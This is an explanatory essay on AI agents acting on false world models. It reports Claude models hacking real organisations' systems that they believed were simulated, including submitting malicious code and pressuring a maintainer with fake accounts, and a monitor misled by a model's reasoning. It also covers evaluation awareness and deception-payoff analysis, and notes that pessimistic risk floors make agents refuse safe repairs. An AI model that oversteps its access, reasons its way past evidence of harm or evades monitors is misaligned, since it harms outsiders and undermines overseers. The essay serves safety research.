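A seller earns more at the low price, whatever its rival charges. But if the two sellers always change their prices together, each will see only earnings of 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high one, and will conclude that the high price is better. Customers will also seem less sensitive to price than they are, because a seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.03 in sales when its rival does the same, but would lose 0.09 if it raised its price alone.

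The sellers can set matching prices without any agreement. Each algorithm takes the average profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and charges the price with the highest total. Suppose there are only two prices and demand has no random variation. Each seller tries both prices in the first two periods. Whether they use the same order or opposite orders, their records are then identical, so they make the same choices from then on. Hansen and colleagues proved that the share of periods in which they charge the low price then falls to zero.

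This is hidden misfit, because each seller's model correctly predicts that seller's profits. Even a seller that began to record its rival's price would learn nothing from it, because the two prices never differ. It would discover the error only if it changed its own price while its rival's stayed the same.

Random variation in demand can cause this, because it gives the sellers different records and they then test prices at different times. In simulations with 91 possible prices and 2 million periods, prices stayed high only when experiments gave clear results. The median price was 0.47 when chance could change a period's profit by up to 10 in either direction, and 0.75 when it could change profit by only 0.1. With the smaller variation, each seller earned about 81 per cent of what it could have earned against its rival's actual prices.

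A simple change to the algorithm also solved the problem. When each seller picked a price at random in one period out of 100, and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit, prices fell to about 0.41 at every level of noise. This supports the missing-experience view, because a little independent exploration corrected the behaviour even though the sellers' models still left out the competitor. It worked because these algorithms keep a separate average for each price. Xu and colleagues' sycophantic agent, which had one number for two actions, needed far more exploration.

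The sellers may not want the correction. A seller that learned the truth alone could undercut its rival and earn a third more for a while, but if both learned it, they would end up at 0.40 and earn a quarter less than before. Hansen and colleagues point out that competing firms may therefore share an interest in staying "willfully misspecified", at their customers' expense.

Evidence from real markets is weaker. Hansen and colleagues examined the prices of 830 products on Amazon in 2014 and 2015. For some products the top two sellers' prices moved almost in step, and for others they were nearly unrelated. Products with steadier demand, judged by the flow of new reviews, tended to have prices that moved together more closely, and their top two sellers charged more relative to other sellers. The theory predicts both patterns, but the researchers didn't know which algorithms the sellers used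 or what their costs were, and they do not claim that their mechanism caused these patterns.

High prices alone would not prove that sellers have a wrong model. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues) shows that prices can stay above the competitive level even when each algorithm serves its own seller's revenue and contains no threat to punish a rival for undercutting. A regulator who forced sellers to account for competitors might therefore remove only one cause of high prices.

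### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during hacking exercises, in which a model has to find hidden data on a practice network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes what each model appeared to believe and how each incident ended.

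| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | What ended the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | The session ran out of time |
| An internal research model | Other competitors' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It lost access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |

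Only the research model stopped because it had corrected its belief. Its recovery may have been lucky, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have had about a 94 per cent chance of stopping within 500 actions. If a model that has carried on once is likely to carry on again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

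Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated three of the cases as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It judged their behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning, and pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm, which it calls recklessness.

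The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1 per cent of its actions.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because a good simulation would also produce realistic results, so an agent that trusts its instructions has some reason to discount each one. But its confidence in the simulation should fall as realistic results accumulate, and Mythos 5's confidence rose. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Up to 88 per cent of the answers acknowledged that they might soon after the model committed to its plan, but almost none did by the time it carried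 out the plan. At other times, the model acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read.

Mythos 5 had ample evidence, and the truth was among the possibilities it could consider, so neither missing experience nor a misspecified model class explains its error. A learner that used Bayes' rule would not have made this error, because its progress on a task would not affect how it interpreted evidence.

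A more accurate belief only partly changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic edited the record to make the outside world look more real. At one decision point, this raised the share of cases in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still went ahead about 45 per cent of the time. It abandoned its original plan only after an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of runs.

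An agent can be reckless even if it is probably right that its target isn't real. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent. But if harming an outsider is a thousand times as bad as failing the exercise, then even at a 1 per cent chance, the expected harm from continuing is ten times as bad as failing.

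The research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did when the inserted statement was that the situation was simulated. By the rough test of whether an agent would stop if it had a correct model, its world model was at fault. However, the false belief tended to come back in a new form. When the model was given only clear evidence that its surroundings were real, it left those targets alone but always began to search for others that might be simulated.

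The model's original target shut down partway through the exercise, which made its task impossible. When Anthropic added an instruction that the model could end such a task without penalty, the model stopped searching and ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering the shutdown. This supports the reward-or-goal view, because the instruction removed the harm by changing what the model stood to lose, without correcting its beliefs about the internet.

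Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, and further evidence of this had no effect, but 75 per cent of its answers included a claim that it had authorisation. When Anthropic edited the output of the company's system to include a notice forbidding access, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A direct note from the operator stopped the activity altogether. If Anthropic had tested only whether the model recognised the company as real, it would have missed the mistaken belief about authorisation.

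A false belief can also mislead an agent's overseers. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through an automated monitor it uses to find dangerous behaviour after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to make the same mistake.

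Training probably contributes to the belief that it is in a simulation. Many of the environments Anthropic trains its models in are simulated, so a model that assumes this will usually be right during training, and nothing will contradict it. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. Such behaviour became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause.

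These incidents cannot show that a model had reached a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium requires a learner whose behaviour stays the same as its experience accumulates, but each run lasted at most 34 hours and began with the same trained network, which kept nothing from earlier runs. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company by mistake, so the error is repeatable, but no run could have learned from another. To look for an equilibrium, researchers would need an agent that carried its records from task to task and found out afterwards whom it had harmed.

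### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026, but here the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, although no real-world harm resulted.

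In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. As in Anthropic's incidents, the remedy came from outside the model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor runs in real time.

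Newer models have behaved better in simulated versions of these exercises. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

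Awareness of being tested is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Every case was an evaluation, so the figure does not show how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it suspected a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, and one task in 1,000 were a test, about 50 of every 51 suspicions would be wrong.

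When a model wrongly suspects that it is being tested, the effect depends on how it responds to that suspicion. If it becomes more careful, the mistake makes it safer in real use, but its test results will be too favourable, and it would behave worse if it got better at recognising real work. If it believes that nothing in a test matters, as Mythos 5 seemed to, the mistake removes its restraint when the consequences are real.

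Researchers don't yet know which effect is larger in current models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge using measurements of the model's internal states found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic did not report whether this made the choices better or worse. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences may be real. A model that reliably acted this way would avoid this error whether or not it believed it was being tested.

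A model that wrongly decides a person is simulated has little chance to learn from its mistake, because it will usually finish the task without finding out. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, an evaluator might dismiss the harm because the model correctly recognised a test, and overlook what the same model would do if it mistook a real situation for one.

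## Whether to repair the reward, the beliefs or the means of correction

Pausing a test stops an agent from doing harm in that test but doesn't repair the agent. For a lasting remedy, developers can change the reward, what the agent can believe, or how easily people can correct it later. Xu and colleagues recommend changing what the agent can believe, because they consider repairs to the reward too fragile.

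### Changing the reward

The agent in their sycophancy model assumes that the approval rates for honest and agreeing answers add up to one. It is therefore certain to end up honest only if the rate for honest answers is above half and the rate for agreeing answers is below half.

Suppose agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent, and the agent has always agreed. Developers then have to make agreement fail more often. If fact-checkers examined a random quarter of the answers that agree with a false claim, and withdrew any approval those answers had won, agreement's approval rate would fall to 45 per cent. An agent that had already given 1,000 agreeing answers would need to give about 2,000 more before its failures outnumbered its successes. If the fact-checkers examined half of the answers, the rate would fall to 30 per cent and the agent would switch after about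 500 more.

Xu and colleagues call this strategy brittle because a new setting can move the approval rates out of the safe region, which makes agreement rationalizable again. But the agent may not go back to agreeing. Suppose it has become honest and the fact-checkers leave, so that agreement would again win approval 60 per cent of the time. The agent doesn't discover this because it no longer agrees with anybody, and its honest answers keep succeeding. The repair is fragile where honest answers often fail. Among users who approve of honesty 40 per cent of the time and of agreement 30 per cent, this agent would come to agree in a third of its answers, although honesty would still win approval more often.

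A change in payoffs can also stop the overconfident deceiver, which cannot believe that its risk of detection is above 10 per cent. Xu and colleagues hold that beliefs govern this kind of deception and the size of the penalty does not. However, the penalty appears in their own formula for the critical risk, below which the agent prefers to deceive:

critical risk = (S − H) / (S − F)

Here S is the payoff from successful deception, H the payoff from honesty and F the payoff when overseers catch the agent. With their values of 100, 10 and −100, the critical risk is 0.45. If F were −1,000, it would be about 0.08, and the agent can believe in a risk that high. An agent that began with equal weight on every risk from 0 to 0.1 would still try deception, but would typically stop after its overseers had caught it four times. If F were below −1,700, it would never try deception, though its estimate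 of the risk would still be far too low.

### Limiting what the agent can believe

Xu and colleagues' alternative, Subjective Model Engineering, aims to limit the agent to beliefs under which the harmful action never looks worthwhile. In the deception model, every risk the agent can believe in must be above the critical risk. They suggest three ways to achieve this.

One proposal is to divide the system into a planner and a risk assessor, and to build the assessor so that it cannot report a risk below a fixed floor. The assessor would use a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An ordinary sigmoid can give values very close to 0, so designers would have to rescale it, for example to run from 0.9 to 1. The floor also has no effect if the planner ignores the assessor's figure, as the actor in the coin game ignored its critic.

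Developers could instead choose training data with many examples of failure, ambiguity and caution, so that the agent starts out giving very little weight to optimistic beliefs. Because that weight is not zero, an agent that learned of enough successful deceptions would still become optimistic.

The third suggestion is to find the parts of the network that represent the probability of detection, and either remove them or hold them at a safe value. Xu and colleagues argue that removal would be permanent, whereas fine-tuning only suppresses these parts. But an agent that cannot represent the risk of detection may ignore it, which would make deception look better to the agent. Holding the value high avoids this problem if the agent cannot work out the risk another way.

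### When the stakes rise

A fixed floor also has to be high enough for the largest gain the agent will ever encounter. In the table, the payoff from honesty stays at 10 and the payoff from detection at −100, while the gain from successful deception increases.

| Gain from successful deception | Critical risk | What an agent that puts the risk at 0.9 expects deception to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | −80 |
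| 1,000 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 910 |

At a gain of 1,000, the agent is indifferent between honesty and deception, and at 10,000 it deceives. A floor of 0.99 would prevent deception only for gains below 10,900. If the penalty always equalled the gain, the critical risk would stay below one half, and a floor of 0.9 would be more than enough. But overseers may be unable to do anything worse to an AI system than shut it down, while its potential gain from deceiving them may grow with its abilities.

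Higher stakes also change the role of the false belief. Suppose the true risk is 0.7. At a gain of 100, an accurate model would also deter the agent, so the floor only saves it from learning this by trying deception. At a gain of 1,000, deception earns 230 on average, and the false belief only hides this from the agent.

False beliefs also make an agent refuse safe actions. Suppose a repair to a program is worth 50 if it works and −20 if it fails, and it fails 5 per cent of the time. The repair is worth 46.5 on average, but an agent that cannot estimate the risk of failure at less than 90 per cent expects it to be worth −13 and leaves the program broken. If the risk assessor reports every lower risk as 90 per cent, a plan that fails 1 per cent of the time also looks as dangerous as one that fails 80 per cent of the time, and an agent choosing between them will take the one with the larger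 potential reward.

Designers could apply the floor only to deception, but then the system has to recognise when it is planning to deceive. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated, so a floor that applied only to attacks on real systems might never have been triggered.

### Pessimism that depends on the evidence

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is pessimistic only about what its evidence leaves open. It selects world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score. If it thinks a mentor might do much better, it lets the mentor choose the next action.

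They proved that, like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that if β is close enough to one, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event that has never happened before. Its designers don't need to be able to define the event, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it.

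The proof uses an altered copy of the true model, in which the event leads to zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can count against it. As long as the copy is among the models the agent keeps, any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Leike and Hutter used a similar device, a "hell" that experience never rules out, to keep an agent following a bad policy.

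A larger promised gain does not weaken this protection, because the agent considers only the worst case. With the floor of 0.9, however, there is still a 10 per cent chance of success, and a big enough gain makes that chance worth taking. Cohen and Hutter's agent can also stop being pessimistic about safe actions. If the mentor restarts a server for the first time and rewards continue, that refutes the model in which a restart leads to disaster, and the agent may then restart servers itself. It can even improve on the mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails at random although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

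However, β may have to be extremely high. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the weight of the altered copy relative to it. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, keeping the chance of a violation below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999. Such an agent would leave a great many harmless novelties to its mentor, at least at first. It also needs too much computation to be practical unless its model class is very simple, and the theorem gives no protection against harms that the mentor has already caused.

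The proofs assume that the model class contains the true model. Even with a β of 0.99999, the coin learner that became certain of 0.6 would keep only that model, so pessimism would change nothing.

### Checking actions against a separate model

Another approach checks the agent's actions from outside instead of correcting its beliefs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Because the verifier relies on the world model, errors in that model can make the guarantee wrong.

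Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier to check policies using a separate world model, which people can ideally inspect, and a specification of what is acceptable regardless of what the agent expects to gain. Xu and colleagues object that a policy could pass the check in the agent's own world model and still be catastrophic, but the verifier would not rely on that model. If the specification forbids deception, an agent would gain no advantage with the verifier by underestimating its risk of detection.

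Xu and colleagues also object that checking a fixed policy ignores what the agent will learn later, which is a real problem if the agent keeps learning after the check. They would instead require that no harmful action be rationalizable. But working out which actions are rationalizable requires knowing how the environment responds to each one, so their test needs an accurate world model too.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much an inaccurate model weakens a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000, but 99 per cent if ε is one in 100,000.

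They reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. Where people are hard to predict, the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier can check all of them. A model of users built this way could allow any pair of approval rates, and so avoid the sycophantic agent's mistake. They also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit.

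Some assumptions will still fail. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check whether the model's assumptions hold while the car is driving, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions. Such monitors can catch visible misfit but not hidden misfit.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) derives a limit on the probability of harm that allows for doubt about which theory of the world is true. The limit is the largest product of any theory's current weight and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ · w, where w is the true theory's initial weight. It holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ and w are both 0.1, a theory with a weight of 1 per cent that predicts certain harm raises the limit to 100 per cent. A safeguard that used this limit would block many harmless actions. The proof again assumes that the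 true theory is among those considered.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed safety since 2024. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that it dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for this work because it expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million will instead go to tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. She also thinks timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. Software is a sensible place to start, since modelling what a program will do is much easier than modelling how a person will respond to advice.

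### Keeping the agent correctable

If nobody can be sure of having the right model, people need to be able to correct the agent later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, study agents that can change how they learn. They call such an agent teachable if, after any series of changes it is allowed to make to itself, it can still absorb new information from people and use it in its beliefs and decisions. This information includes corrections, revised rules and new goals. An agent that keeps updating may still fail this test, for example if it treats each correction as an isolated exception.

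Wang and colleagues describe three ways an agent can lose teachability. It may discard concepts that don't help it earn rewards, such as consent, which leaves its model class too narrow and makes corrections involving those concepts look like noise. It may give human feedback less and less weight while it continues to learn from task rewards. Or it may begin to reject changes to itself that would make it easier to correct. They argue that the pursuit of reward could cause any of these even if the agent isn't hostile, because corrections can reduce the reward it expects.

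They illustrate the idea with a small classification task. One learner stopped training at a fixed limit, and another trained to 2.4 times that limit. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. The researchers then gave both learners the same limited correction and tested them on new examples of what it was meant to teach. The first learner's accuracy improved by 0.50 percentage points and the second's by 0.44, which is 11.8 per cent less when calculated from the unrounded figures. Relative to how far the correction moved each learner's parameters, the second learner's improvement was 23.4 per cent smaller.

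This is weak evidence. The two improvements differ by only 0.06 percentage points, which is smaller than the margins the paper reports for them (±0.39 and ±0.33). Neither learner changed its own way of learning, since one only trained for longer. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy example.

They propose testing correctability directly, by giving a system a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not cover. Suppose testers try this on the sycophantic agent after it has given 1,000 agreeing answers, and users approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 90 per cent of honest ones. If the testers make it give 300 honest answers, it will switch to honesty and pass the test. But it will then expect users to approve of only about 52 per cent of its honest answers, so its model of users will still be badly wrong.

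Wang and colleagues also propose a "plasticity reserve", capacity for learning that only corrections can use. Under another rule they propose, the agent may change itself only if it stays useful and teachable. Something outside the agent's control has to enforce this rule, or the agent could edit the rule as well.

Teachability has limits even if all this works. Somebody has to notice the error, which is difficult when the misfit is hidden, and know the right answer. A perfectly teachable chatbot will learn to flatter if its teachers reward flattery. The proposal also conflicts with Subjective Model Engineering, which deliberately makes some beliefs impossible. An agent with a fixed floor of 0.9 cannot learn that a risk is low, even from people who have good reason to say so. Developers could reduce the conflict by keeping the floor in a separate module that they, but not the agent, can adjust.

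### Which remedy suits which error

| Error | What can fix it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favours the harmful action | A different reward | A more accurate world model |
| The agent has learned the wrong goal | Training on cases where the right and wrong goals conflict | A more accurate world model |
| The agent has never tried the better action | Trials if the action is safe, a mentor if it may not be | A higher reward for the untried action |
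| The model class is too narrow, with hidden misfit | A wider class and trials of other actions | A monitor that compares predictions with results |
| The model class is too narrow, with visible misfit | A wider class, with a monitor and a safe backup in the meantime | More data of the same kind |
| The agent misreads or ignores its evidence | Outside checks on its conclusions, and training that makes corrections take effect | More evidence |

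Some errors need two remedies at once. If developers only widen the sycophantic agent's model class, it will still have no experience of honesty, and if they only make it give a few honest answers, it will go back to agreeing. Once its model class is wider, a few honest answers can be enough to change its behaviour.
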